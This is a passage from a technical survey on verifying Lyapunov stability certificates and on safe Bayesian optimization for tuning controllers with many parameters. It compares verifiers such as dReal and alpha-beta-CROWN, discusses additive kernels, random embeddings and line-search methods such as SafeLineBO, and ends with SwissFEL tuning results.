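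Run times vary widely even for small systems. In *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Serry, Li and colleagues, 2025), dReal took 402 seconds for a Van der Pol oscillator and 3,491 seconds for a two-dimensional power system. For a four-dimensional power system, it did not finish in seven days.

In the ten-minute comparison by Zanotta and colleagues, two combinations of a neural network and an SMT solver handled at most two dimensions. A third, which used a shallow network with a simple formula to keep v positive, handled up to ten. So the architecture of v can matter as much as the number of dimensions, although the linear test system was an easy case for all three.

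### Passing whole boxes through a network

Bound propagation gives tighter bounds on a neural network's output. It takes a box of states, calculates linear upper and lower bounds on the first layer's output, and uses those to bound each later layer in turn. If the final bounds don't settle whether the Lyapunov condition holds throughout the box, it splits the box. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle thousands of boxes at once.

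The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Serry and colleagues used it to verify the four-dimensional power system on which dReal had failed. Verification took 358 seconds for the two-dimensional oscillator and 295 seconds for the two-dimensional power system. Most of that time went into restarting the tool for each candidate level c.

α,β-CROWN works better for some forms of the decrease condition than for others. Serry and colleagues treated discrete-time systems, where the condition compares the network's output at two states. Wei and colleagues treated continuous-time systems under disturbances, where the condition contains the network's gradient. In their tests, α,β-CROWN verified this condition for a pendulum in a few seconds but returned invalid numbers or an error for the other five systems.

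### The Lipschitz-network verifier of July 2026

Wei and colleagues designed their networks for verification. Each layer has a built-in slope limit, from which they derive explicit limits on the second and third derivatives of the whole network. For the usual designs of this kind, the second-derivative limit grows linearly with the number of layers and the third-derivative limit grows quadratically, both much more slowly than for ordinary networks. They then use these limits in the gradient and curvature formula above and in a third-order version of it.

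They tested the verifier on six simulated systems. The table compares how long the verifier and dReal took to check the decrease condition for a two-layer network v.

| System | State coordinates | dReal | Wei and colleagues, on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 989 s in two of four runs, over 1 hour in the others | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | 3.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | about 107 s in one of four runs, over 1 hour in the others | 1.3 s |
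| Cart-pole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | over 6 hours | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

The GPU accounts for only part of the new method's advantage. On an ordinary processor, which dReal also uses, the method took 89 seconds for the cart-pole and 1.9 hours for the quadrotor. It did not finish in 12 hours for the arm.

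Going from six to eight coordinates multiplied the GPU time by 68. If two further steps did the same, a system with twelve coordinates would take about five years, though this is only a rough estimate because the systems also differ in other ways. Halving the slope limit of the arm's network cut the time to 5.1 hours, but Wei and colleagues caution that such speedups come partly from a loss of relative precision, since v becomes flatter while the tolerance stays the same.

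The certified regions are also modest. The pendulum's region covers 72 percent of the box of states under study, and the cart-pole's covers 5.4 percent, which is still a large improvement over the 0.19 percent certified for a standard linear controller on the cart-pole. Because the disturbance never stops, the certificate guarantees only that the state ends up near the target and stays there. The check therefore excludes a ball around the target. For the arm, this ball has a radius of 0.24, while the box allows joint positions to vary by about 0.5 to 0.6 in each direction.

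Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required grows rapidly with dimension and that verification can eventually become intractable. They suggest exploiting decentralized structure as one remedy.

### Certificates for networks of subsystems

Some large systems consist of small parts that influence one another weakly, such as the generators in a power grid. A compositional certificate gives each part its own Lyapunov function and limits how much the other parts can raise it. With two parts, suppose that

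$$\dot v_1 \le -2v_1 + v_2, \qquad \dot v_2 \le -2v_2 + v_1$$

Adding these shows that v₁ + v₂ falls at a rate of at least v₁ + v₂, so the whole system settles. If the coupling terms were 3v₂ and 3v₁, the same sum could rise, and the certificate would fail even if each part were stable on its own.

Each inequality involves only one part and its neighbours. Suppose a system has ten parts with two state coordinates each, and each part depends on one neighbour. Each of the ten checks then covers four coordinates. On a grid with τ = 0.01, that makes 16 billion points in total, compared with 10⁶⁰ for all 20 coordinates together. In 2024 Jun Liu and colleagues used this idea with neural Lyapunov functions for interconnected nonlinear systems. The computation grows exponentially with the size of a neighbourhood, but only in proportion to the number of parts. This does not help with a machine whose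 coordinates all interact strongly.

### Estimating the worst state from samples

*SCORE* instead estimates the largest value of v̇ in the region from samples, and accepts the region if a confidence limit on that value is below zero.

1. Start many random walks at states spread evenly over the region. Each walk moves uphill on v̇, with some random noise added to every step.
2. Divide the walks into blocks and keep only the highest final value of v̇ from each block.
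3. Fit an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. This family of distributions describes the largest of many random draws, as the normal distribution describes averages. With a negative shape parameter ξ, it has a finite upper end at μ − σ/ξ, where μ and σ are its location and scale.
4. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence limit for that end point. Accept the region if the limit is negative and the fit passes a standard statistical test.

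Zanotta and colleagues ran this procedure on a linear system with 500 state coordinates, at a nominal confidence of 99.99 percent and within the ten-minute limit. The compute needed for each step depends on the gradient calculation, which remains fast in high dimensions. They also applied the statistical method to the polynomial v from the sum-of-squares program for the Van der Pol oscillator, to test how much it loses relative to the exact method. It certified 83 percent of the true region, compared with 95 percent for the exact method. With a simpler v of their own, it certified 37 percent.

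The 500-dimensional result shows that the procedure runs at that size, but the system tested is linear and can be checked more simply. A linear system is stable exactly when all the eigenvalues of its matrix have negative real parts, and a laptop can compute the eigenvalues of a 500-by-500 matrix in about a second. A nonlinear system may have an isolated pocket of bad states, which a statistical certificate cannot rule out. The 99.99 percent figure holds only if the walks have run long enough to sample the region according to their theoretical long-run distribution. Zanotta and colleagues state that finite runs cannot establish this without a separate analysis of each problem, and they call the result a "conditional statistical certificate". The goodness-of-fit test can detect a poor fit, but not a pocket that no walk entered.

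Starting the walks evenly over the region has limited benefit in 500 dimensions, because nearly all of them start near the outer boundary. A copy of the region shrunk to 90 percent of its width contains only about 10⁻²³ of the original volume. The walks therefore find a violation further inside only if they drift to it.

The end point is also hard to estimate in high dimensions. The paper's theorem gives ξ = −p/N, where N is the number of coordinates and p is 2 for an ordinary rounded peak. With N = 500, ξ is −0.004, so the end point lies 250 scale units above μ. A fitted value of −0.008 would halve that distance. Resampling measures how much the fit varies with the data, but it does not correct a fit to the wrong part of the distribution.

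The machine in *SCORE* is deterministic, and the probability describes the sampling procedure. When a machine moves randomly, a verifier can prove a probability about the motion itself. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) uses an SMT solver to show that the expected rate of change of v is negative throughout the region v < c, except at the target. The chance that the state ever reaches the boundary v = c is then at most v(x₀)/c, where x₀ is the starting state, since otherwise the expected value of v would have risen. From a state with v = 0.1c, the machine therefore stays in the region and converges to the target with probability at least 90 percent. The proof needs no sampling assumption, but the computation grows with dimension as it does in any other use of an SMT solver.

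### Adding the error of a learned model

All of these tests except the grid method of Berkenkamp and colleagues used known equations of motion. A safe learner has only a model f̂ of the true dynamics f, perhaps a physical model with a learned correction. A verifier given only f̂ certifies the model's behaviour, and the real machine may behave differently.

On the grid, the error of the model enters through u(x). Written out, and leaving aside the limits from earlier rounds, the condition is

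$$v(x) - v(\mu(x)) > L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x) + L_{\Delta v}\,\tau$$

where μ(x) is the predicted next state. The predicted decrease has to exceed one allowance for the model's error and another for the gaps in the grid. More data reduce the first allowance and a finer grid reduces the second, and neither can make up for the other. In this theorem σ is the sum of the standard deviations of all predicted coordinates, so twelve equally uncertain coordinates require six times the allowance of two.

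For continuous motion, Wei and colleagues describe how to treat the model error as a disturbance. If ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε(x) throughout the region under the given controller, it is enough to verify that

$$\nabla v(x)^\top \hat f(x) + \|\nabla v(x)\|\,\varepsilon(x) < 0$$

since an error can raise v fastest when it points along the gradient. Their guarantee is then as strong as the error bound: certain if ε is a hard limit, and valid with a stated probability if ε comes from a GP's confidence interval. They leave the task of finding ε to other methods.

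The error limits where the certificate holds. Suppose v is half the squared distance to the target, ‖x‖ is that distance, and v falls at a rate of 0.5‖x‖² under the model. With an ε of 0.05, the condition holds only for states more than 0.1 from the target. If each of twelve coordinates can be wrong by 0.05, ε is 0.17 and the condition holds only for states more than 0.35 away. Wei and colleagues used small disturbances in their largest tests. The robot arm's links weigh 4 kilograms together, and the disturbance was a vertical force of at most 0.025 newtons, about the weight of 2.5 grams. The tests do not show how much more error the arm's certificate could tolerate.

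A learned ε also makes the check slower. For a squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1 and length scale ℓ, the slope of σ can be as large as 1/ℓ, so the slope of ε = βσ can be as large as β/ℓ. This slope adds to the constant K in the slope-only version of branch-and-bound, whose worst-case number of boxes is proportional to K^d. Where the error term dominates K, doubling β can multiply the number of boxes by 2^d. It also doubles the allowance at every state.

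The error bound must hold at all states simultaneously, because the Lyapunov argument fails if v rises at even one state on the machine's path. The pendulum run's fixed β of 2 does not provide such a bound, and even an exact verifier cannot make up for that.

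## Additive structure and low-dimensional embeddings

The growth rates so far apply to kernels that let every input interact with every other. Many machines are simpler, in that a score may be a sum of effects that each involve a few gains, or may depend on only a few combinations of gains. A learner that assumes such a structure can work with far less data, but its certificates are reliable only if the assumption holds.

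### Sums of small parts

Kandasamy, Schneider and Póczos (2015), in *High Dimensional Bayesian Optimisation and Bandits via Additive Models*, split the D inputs into M groups and wrote the unknown function as

$$f(x) = f^{(1)}(x^{(1)}) + \dots + f^{(M)}(x^{(M)})$$

where x⁽ʲ⁾ contains the inputs in group j. If each part has its own kernel, the kernel for f is the sum of these kernels, known as an additive kernel. The formulas for the GP's mean and standard deviation stay the same.

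The saving comes from a property of determinants. For any two kernel matrices K₁ and K₂,

$$\det\left(I+\tfrac1\lambda(K_1+K_2)\right) \le \det\left(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_1\right)\det\left(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_2\right)$$

so the information gain of an additive kernel is at most the sum of the gains of its parts. For squared-exponential parts with at most d inputs each, Kandasamy and colleagues bound the total after n trials by a constant times D dᵈ (ln n)^(d+1). The size of the largest group is in the exponent, while the total number of inputs is only a factor. Rolland, Scarlett and colleagues (2018), in *High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization via Additive Models with Overlapping Groups*, proved the same bound for groups that share inputs.

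In the earlier example of twenty inputs with three uncorrelated values each, an unstructured function can have a separate value at each of the 3.5 billion combinations. If the function is a sum of ten functions of two inputs each, 81 numbers determine it. When r numbers determine the function, the kernel matrix has rank at most r, and the information gain is at most (r/2) ln(1 + n/(rλ)) for n ≥ r. The table uses 10,000 trials, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and δ = 0.01. In the last row, r is the number of trials.

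| Assumed structure | Numbers that determine the function | Limit on information gain | √(2(γ + 1 + ln 100)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 single inputs | 41 | 207 | 20.6 |
| 10 separate pairs | 81 | 382 | 27.8 |
| All 190 possible pairs | 801 | 2,856 | 75.6 |
| None | 3.5 billion | 23,076 | 214.9 |

Additive structure also improves how the usual error bound, γₙ/√n, scales with n. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and twenty inputs, the bound grows like n^0.3. If the kernel is instead a sum over ten pairs of inputs, the bound shrinks like n^−0.21, the same rate as in a two-input problem, though it is ten times as large. The bound shrinks only if each group has fewer than 2ν = 5 inputs.

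The norm bound B, the other term in β, does not shrink. If ten parts each have norm 1 under their own kernels, and each kernel is given weight 0.1 in the sum so that the total prior variance is 1, the norm of the summed function can be as high as 10.

Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm, Add-GP-UCB, replaces σ(x) with the sum of the parts' standard deviations, so a program can search each group separately. This sum is safe to use because it is never smaller than the true σ, but it can be far too large. With two equal parts and one noise-free measurement, the true σ at the measured setting is 0, while the parts' standard deviations are 0.5 each and add up to 1. Rolland and colleagues trace an error in the performance proof for Add-GP-UCB to this gap, though the error does not affect the bound on information gain. A safe learner can use the sum to search for candidates and the exact σ to certify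 them.

### What a missed interaction does to a certificate

With an additive kernel, a single trial can certify far more settings. If ten groups contribute equally to the prior variance, a setting that differs from the tried one in only one group has a correlation of at least 0.9 with it, however much the gains in that group change. In the example from the first section, where one trial scored 2 and the threshold was 0, a correlation of 0.9 gave a lower bound of 0.89 at two standard deviations. That trial would therefore certify any change to a single group, and also a change to two groups at once, with a lower bound of 0.37. With a β of 10, to match the norm bound above, it would not certify either kind of change.

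This reach is justified only if the groups do not interact. Suppose the true safety function of two gains is f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 3x₁x₂, with a safety threshold of 0. Exact measurements at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) all return 1. A model that adds a function of x₁ to a function of x₂ must then predict f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1 at (1, 1), with a standard deviation of zero. The true value there is −2, which is unsafe. Increasing β does not help, because it multiplies a standard deviation of zero, and further trials along the two axes would never reveal the error.

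Products of this kind are common in control. When one controller sets the target for another, the strength of the overall response depends on the product of their gains. A cautious learner could look for interactions by changing both gains slightly. At (0.5, 0.5) the example function is 0.25, which is still safe but far below the predicted 1. The GP's error bars would not widen after this mismatch, so the program would need a separate test to reject the additive model.

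Including every pair, as in the third row of the table, protects against this failure but not against a missed interaction among three gains.

### Choosing the groups

Twenty inputs can be divided into ten pairs in 654,729,075 ways, so Kandasamy and colleagues tried only a few random groupings every 25 trials and kept the one that made the data most likely. Rolland and colleagues learned a graph that connects any two inputs that interact. With twenty inputs, the graph has 190 possible connections. Their program repeatedly reconsiders these one at a time, and includes or omits each with a probability that depends on how well the graph explains the data with and without it.

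In their tests on synthetic functions, the learned graph contained few of the true connections early on and approached the true graph as data accumulated. This is bad for safe exploration, because the model leaves out the most interactions when the learner has the least data. The confidence bound also requires a kernel fixed in advance, but the program chooses the kernel from the scores, as does a tree-based method reviewed in *On Thompson Sampling and Bilateral Uncertainty in Additive Bayesian Optimization* (2025).

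Ordinary optimization tolerates incorrect groups of inputs well. In one test by Kandasamy and colleagues, a function of 24 inputs had two groups of 11 and two inputs with no effect. Models with smaller, incorrect groups found better settings than the model with the correct groups, partly because a simple model needs less data. A safety certificate, however, needs a confidence interval that includes the error from incorrect groups, and the model's interval leaves that error out.

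### Six gains on a motor

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) developed SafeCtrlBO for machines with roughly 6 to 20 coupled gains. Its kernel is built from one squared-exponential kernel per gain, each with its own variance and length scale. The first-order part is the sum of these kernels, the second-order part is the sum of the products of all pairs, and so on. The engineer chooses which orders to include and how to weight them.

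In its exploration stage, SafeCtrlBO tries the most uncertain of the certified settings close to the safety threshold, rather than searching for expanders. It then looks for the best score within the safe set. Since every trial comes from the safe set, the joint safety guarantee is the same as SafeOpt's, under the same conditions on β, the kernel and the norm.

The exploration guarantee is much weaker. It requires a geometric condition on how uncertainty grows toward the boundary, and without that condition the paper calls the rule a heuristic. For a first-order kernel, the theorem's sufficient number of exploration trials is

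$$t^* \ge \prod_{j=1}^{D}\left\lceil\frac{\sigma_f\sqrt{D}\,w_j}{\ell_j\,e}\right\rceil$$

where w_j is the width of the reachable region along gain j, ℓ_j the length scale, σ_f the amplitude of the kernel and e the standard deviation that the user will tolerate. If the region is two length scales wide, σ_f is 1 and e is 0.5, this is a million trials for six gains and about 10²⁵ for twenty. The proof covers the region with a full grid and so makes no use of the additive structure. For a first-order function of six gains, 55 exact measurements (one at the seed and nine more along each axis) would determine the value at all million grid points.

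Wang and colleagues first tested SafeCtrlBO on standard functions with two, six and ten inputs, with 100 runs on each. It never crossed the safety threshold, though the team had set its kernel by hand. On the ten-input function, a method without safety constraints crossed the threshold in 12,557 of 20,000 trials.

They then tuned six controller gains on a real electric motor, two for the speed controller and four for the two current controllers nested inside it. Each method had five runs of 100 trials. The best controller from SafeCtrlBO reduced the speed overshoot from 11.8 to 0.96 radians per second, while the best from SwarmStageOpt, a two-stage relative of SafeOptSwarm, reduced it to 6.1. Replacing the expander search cut the time per trial from about 48 to 28 seconds.

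SafeCtrlBO also crossed its thresholds 39 times in those 500 trials, as often as SafeOptSwarm. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the crossings were of soft limits on performance or steady-state error, and that no trial broke the hard limit on signal energy, which protects the motor from excessive current. This is reassuring about the motor, but the crossings still raise doubts about the method because it certifies soft and hard limits in the same way. An average of about eight violations per run suggests that the confidence intervals were too narrow, and the hard limit may have held because the trials never came near it.

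The motor experiment provides little evidence about scaling, because its kernel included interactions of every order up to six. This avoids missed interactions but gives up the slower growth of information gain. A follow-up, *Robotic Control Optimization Through Kernel Selection in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), describes the computation for such kernels as too demanding and uses existing data to select the most important terms, but dropping the others risks missing interactions.

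### Agents that share settings only with their neighbours

When several machines work together, there may be no single program that knows all the gains. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, studied agents arranged in a row. Each agent tunes its own parameters and knows those of its immediate neighbours, and all agents receive the same overall score. With one parameter per agent, each agent's GP has at most three parameters as inputs, however long the row is.

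The same three values can produce different scores because the agents further away are changing their settings too. Tokmak and colleagues treat these changes as drift over time and add the trial number as another input. Their kernel multiplies a Matérn kernel over the parameters by a kernel over time. The time kernel allows the most abrupt changes in the middle of the run, when the other agents are likely to explore most widely.

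In a simulation with eight agents, this method stayed safe and improved the score more than versions without the time input or without communication. A version in which every agent modelled all eight parameters failed to explore because the researchers had to use a coarse grid for that many parameters, although in theory it should have done best. In another simulation, of a line of trucks, four followers each tuned one gain to keep 100 metres behind the truck ahead. They improved over 50 trials without a safety violation.

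The paper gives no safety theorem for the group. Each agent assumes that its drifting function has a bounded norm, but the drift depends on what the other agents try. The agents can also run a combination that none of them certified. For example, an agent may certify the pair (0, 1) for itself and its neighbour while the neighbour chooses 0, so the two run (0, 0). Tokmak and colleagues note that the first agent may then keep proposing (0, 1) without ever measuring it. To reduce this problem, one agent per round sets its neighbours' parameters as well as its own. Agents further away still choose their own.

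### Searching a random subspace

An additive function can depend on every input. Embedding methods instead assume that a few combinations of inputs account for all the variation, so the function has a low effective dimension. The best-known example is REMBO, which Hutter and colleagues introduced in their paper on Bayesian optimization in a billion dimensions. REMBO draws a random matrix A with D rows and d columns and optimizes g(y) = f(Ay), which has only d inputs.

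To see why this works, suppose f varies only within a subspace of dimension d_e, and the columns of a matrix Φ are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Then f(x) depends only on Φᵀx, so Ay matches the score of the best setting x* if ΦᵀAy = Φᵀx*. The matrix ΦᵀA has d_e rows and d columns. If the entries of A are independent Gaussian draws and d ≥ d_e, ΦᵀA has full rank with probability 1, so such a y exists, and A can be drawn without knowing Φ.

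When Ay falls outside the permitted box of inputs, REMBO clips it to the nearest point in the box. *Re-Examining Linear Embeddings for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Letham et al., 2020) showed that this happens to nearly every point once the embedding has more than two dimensions. For example, with twenty inputs between −1 and 1 and a six-dimensional embedding, the chance that Ay lands inside the box is about 10⁻¹³ for a y of typical length in REMBO's search region. The search therefore takes place almost entirely on the surface of the box, where the clipping distorts the function and makes it vary faster on some faces than on others.

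Letham and colleagues' alternative, ALEBO, considers only y that map to points inside the box. It also uses a kernel whose distance measure can be stretched and rotated, because a direction in the embedding mixes many inputs. In a six-dimensional embedding of a 100-input function, a standard kernel trained on 100 points predicted the average everywhere, while ALEBO's kernel predicted accurately.

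But staying inside the box makes the best setting harder to reach. For 100 inputs and an effective dimension of six, a six-dimensional embedding almost never contains an optimum. The probability rises to about one half with 12 dimensions and is nearly one with about 20. A 20-dimensional embedding is manageable for ordinary optimization, but it brings back most of the difficulties that the embedding was meant to remove for safe methods. *On the choice of the low-dimensional domain for global optimization* (2017) instead describes the smallest search regions that are certain to contain an optimum when the program maps points back into the box.

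ALEBO beat the other embedding methods at tuning a simulated six-legged robot with 72 parameters, but CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that doesn't model the function, beat them all. Letham and colleagues think this is probably because a small change in the parameters can make the robot fall. Such a sudden drop in performance also violates the norm bound that a GP certificate relies on.

### What safety adds to an embedding

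A safe learner has to start from its seed, but a random subspace through the origin almost surely misses the seed unless the seed is the origin itself. The learner can instead search x₀ + Ay, where x₀ is the seed. Ignoring the limits of the box, the rank argument works as before. *Global optimization using random embeddings* (2021) studies random subspaces through a chosen point and finds that they are more likely to pass near the optimum when that point is close to it, so a good seed should help.

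A greater difficulty is that safety may depend on inputs that do not affect the objective. Suppose a machine has two gains, the objective is 1 − (x₁ − 0.8)², and the machine is safe when g = 0.5 − x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. The seed is (0, 0). An embedding chosen for the objective alone keeps x₂ at 0 and lets the search move only along x₁. If the learner judges safety by the objective value, every step toward x₁ = 0.8 looks like an improvement. But the machine is unsafe once x₁ exceeds 0.5, and at x₁ = 0.8, where the objective is highest, g is −0.3.

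Measuring g along the same line prevents the accident, but the search then stops at x₁ = 0.5. The setting (0.8, 0.3) is safe and has the best possible score, but reaching it requires changing x₂. The embedding therefore has to cover every direction that affects the objective or any safety limit. If the objective and two limits each vary along six directions, with none shared, the embedding needs 18 of the 20 dimensions and barely reduces the dimension of the search.

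Leaving x₂ out of the safety model while its value changes is equally dangerous. If a trial at (0.8, 0.6) gives g = 0.3 and the model records only that x₁ = 0.8 was safe, the model would confidently predict that (0.8, 0) is also safe, when it is unsafe.

*Automated Random Embedding for Practical Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Effective Dimension* finds 50 dimensions sufficient for its ranking dataset, although the ignored dimensions still have a small effect. In such cases, a certificate would have to add a known upper limit on that effect to the confidence interval. It would also have to correct for the way the ignored dimensions distort the fit, as the DTF-GP does for missing waves.

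The embedding also changes distances: a random Gaussian matrix with twenty rows and six columns stretches a typical step by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and the largest stretch is about 7. SafeOpt's slope limit L must therefore be about seven times as large in the embedding. With that correction, slope-based certificates remain valid after clipping, because moving two points to the nearest places in a box never increases the distance between them. Kernel-based certificates generally become invalid, because clipping puts kinks into the function, and a function with kinks has infinite norm under the squared-exponential kernel and the usual Matérn kernels.

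Wei and colleagues work on robots with many parameters and use an embedding designed to preserve distances. Kirschner and colleagues instead use line searches, which can benefit from a low effective dimension without fixing a subspace in advance.

### Longer length scales

Recent results suggest that ordinary optimization may not need special structure. In 2024 Carl Hvarfner, Erik Hellsten and Luigi Nardi showed that a standard GP can match or beat specialized high-dimensional methods if its expected length scale grows with √D. Zhitong Xu, Shandian Zhe and colleagues also found that standard GPs performed very well. In 2025 Leonard Papenmeier, Matthias Poloczek and Luigi Nardi traced many earlier failures to poor starting values for fitting the length scales.

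Multiplying the length scale by √D compensates for the greater distances between points in a D-dimensional space. Two random points in a D-dimensional unit cube have an average squared distance of D/6. With twenty inputs, a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.5 gives two points at that distance a correlation of 0.001, so a trial at one provides almost no information about the other. Multiplying the length scale by √20 raises the correlation to 0.72, the same as for a single input with the original length scale.

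These studies measured how good a setting the program found. For a certificate, however, a longer length scale is a stronger assumption about the machine. With β unchanged, one safe trial certifies a region 4.5 times as wide in every direction, or 10¹³ times the volume in twenty dimensions, ignoring the edges of the cube. The data are the same, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption. With the longer length scale, moving any single gain across its full range leaves a correlation of 0.90, about the same as changing one of ten additive groups. Under either kernel, it is therefore unlikely that one gain can ruin a good controller, but on many machines it can.

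A norm bound should guard against this, but the required B changes with the length scale. Under a squared-exponential kernel, a single bump of width ℓ has infinite norm once the kernel's length scale reaches √2 ℓ, so no finite B would be valid. Under a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, the increase is bounded, but stretching the length scale by √20 can still multiply a function's norm by up to 42. Keeping the old B would then invalidate the certificate, and using a larger B could cancel the wider reach.

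Fitting the length scale to the data is especially risky at the start of a safe run. All the trials come from a small region around the seed, where a good controller's score may hardly change. The most likely length scale is then long, which extends the safe set into regions where the learner has no data.

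## Searching along one line at a time

A random embedding keeps the same subspace for the whole run, so an unlucky draw can exclude the best setting. LineBO, which Kirschner and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches a single line through the parameter space, moves to the best setting it finds there, and then picks another. Over many rounds it can move in every direction. The SafeLineBO version searches each line with SafeOpt.

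1. Start at the safe seed and make it the current best point x̂.
2. Choose a direction l, which fixes how much each parameter changes relative to the others.
3. Restrict the search to the line x̂ + a·l, where a is any number that keeps every parameter within its permitted range.
4. Run SafeOpt on this line until it has found the best reachable setting to within a tolerance ε.
5. Make that setting the new x̂ and return to step 2.

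Each line passes through the current best point, so SafeOpt always has a safe seed. A line also solves the problem of sparse candidates. In ten dimensions, a certified ball of radius 0.1 fills less than a billionth of the unit cube, but a line through its centre stays inside the ball for a length of 0.2. Of 300 candidates spaced evenly along the line, at least 18 are in the ball.

The confidence intervals also shrink faster on a line. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and twenty inputs, the usual error bound γₙ/√n grows with the number of trials. On any single line it shrinks like n^(−1/3), however many parameters the machine has.

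All lines normally share one GP, so measurements on earlier lines help to predict scores on later ones. The joint guarantee then covers the whole run, but β depends on the information gain from all the lines together. If each of 100 lines contributes a gain of 5, the total can be as high as 500, and β can exceed B by as much as 32 for δ = 0.01. With a separate GP for each line, each given a hundredth of the failure probability, β would exceed B by only 5.5, but the measurements from earlier lines would be discarded. Kirschner and colleagues note that using separate models doesn't affect their convergence results as long as the program solves each line accurately enough.

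### Three ways to choose a direction

The simplest choice is a uniformly random direction, which changes all the parameters at once. A second is to change one parameter at a time. The third, called DescentLineBO, estimates the direction in which the score improves fastest. It draws a random function that fits the data so far, takes a small step from x̂ in that function's steepest direction, and measures the score there. With d parameters, it repeats this about 2d times, then uses the slope of the GP's prediction as the direction of the next line.

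In tests without safety limits, changing one parameter at a time worked well on standard functions with two and six inputs. DescentLineBO did particularly well on the ten-input function exp(−4‖x‖²), where the starting score was about the size of the noise. With a safety limit, the line methods found better settings on average over 100 runs than SafeOpt on the two-input function and than SafeOptSwarm on the larger ones. The limit in these tests was a minimum score, so every setting better than the seed was safe.

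The safety theorem does not cover all of DescentLineBO's trials. SafeOpt certifies the trials on the line, but the 2019 procedure for finding the line's direction does not check its trials against the safe set. With 24 parameters, that is 48 unchecked trials per line. Each is a small step from a safe point, which makes an accident less likely. Random and one-parameter directions need no such trials.

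### Two convergence results

The global result is for random directions. If the score has effective dimension d_e, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the best setting found after K lines falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{2/(d_e-1)} + \varepsilon$$

The proof calculates how likely a random line is to pass near the optimum. Around a smooth peak, the settings that score within τ of the best include a ball with a radius of order √τ in the directions that affect the score. A random line hits this ball with probability of order τ^((d_e−1)/2), and the chance that K lines all miss it falls exponentially with K.

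The table shows roughly how many lines are needed to reach an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and the ln(1/δ) factor. The last column shows how many single random points are needed, by the same argument.

| Effective dimension | Lines | Random points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 11 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |

The exponent contains the effective dimension, which the user doesn't need to know, rather than the number of parameters. However, at this accuracy a line improves on a random point by only a factor of ten, and each line takes several trials. Kirschner and colleagues describe the result as a property of random exploration.

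The local result applies near a peak whose downward curvature is between m and M in every direction. If the search stays in that region, the expected shortfall after K lines is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon M d}{m} + \left(1-\frac{m}{Md}\right)^K \Delta_0$$

where Δ₀ is the shortfall at the start. The dimension d enters because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the squared slope. With 40 parameters and M ten times as large as m, reducing the second term a hundredfold takes about 1,840 lines, and the first term is 400 times the error allowed on each line.

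For a squared-exponential kernel, the two terms combine into an error of order d^(3/2) √(ln T/T) after T trials. This is polynomial in d, whereas the global result is exponential in d_e. Still, going from 5 parameters to 40 takes about 512 times as many trials to reach the same error, ignoring logarithms.

Both proofs assume that the program finds the best setting on the entire line. SafeLineBO can search only the part of the line that it can certify as safe starting from x̂, so neither result applies to SafeLineBO without a further condition. The local result does apply if every setting better than the seed is safe and these settings form a convex region.

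### Safe on every line, but unable to turn a corner

Under SafeOpt's assumptions, including a valid β, all trials on all lines are jointly safe with the stated probability. However, SafeLineBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting. Kirschner and colleagues mention a U-shaped safe set as a case that SafeOpt can solve and LineBO cannot.

Suppose there are two parameters, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 4. The left arm of the U contains all settings with x₁ ≤ 1, the right arm those with x₁ ≥ 3, and the base those with x₂ ≤ 1. All other settings are unsafe. The seed is at (0.5, 3.5), near the top of the left arm, and the best setting is at (3.5, 3.5), near the top of the right arm. The score is minus the distance to the best setting, so the seed scores −3.

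A horizontal line from the seed reaches the edge of the left arm at (1, 3.5), which scores −2.5. Further right, the line enters the unsafe gap. Every safe line segment from (1, 3.5) stays at x₁ ≤ 1, where no setting scores above −2.5, so the search cannot improve on that score, whatever directions it tries next.

SafeOpt on a fine two-dimensional grid could go down the left arm, across the base and up the right arm, because it also tries expanders, even when they score poorly. Three lines would be enough to follow the same route, but LineBO never takes it because each new line must start at the best point so far, and the route first passes through worse settings.

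If the safe set is convex, this failure cannot occur, because the straight path from any safe setting to the best safe one is safe. But progress can still be slow. Suppose the machine is safe only when two gains differ by at most 0.05, and the score improves as both increase. A search along the diagonal can get from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in one line, while a search that changes one gain at a time needs about 20 lines because it can move only about 0.1 per line.

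Kirschner and colleagues expect the restriction to matter little in practice, particularly if there are no unsafe settings near the optimum. This is plausible when operators start from a setting that already works well, but less plausible when the best controllers are in a separate safe region, as in GoSafeOpt's robot-arm task.

### The Swiss free-electron laser

SwissFEL, at the Paul Scherrer Institute, accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses. Operators regularly retune it to increase the pulse energy. For the LineBO tests, machine experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters. *Bayesian Optimisation for Fast and Safe Parameter Tuning of SwissFEL* (Kirschner, Nonnenmacher and colleagues, 2019) describes the runs in more detail.

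| Test | Parameters | Runs | Safety limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineBO against Nelder-Mead, a standard search method | 24 | 2 each | none | LineBO improved faster and ended higher |
| SafeLineBO against LineBO | 24 | number not given | minimum pulse energy | only LineBO explored settings far below the limit |
| LineBO | 40 | 1 | none shown | good values after 800 steps, or 15 minutes |

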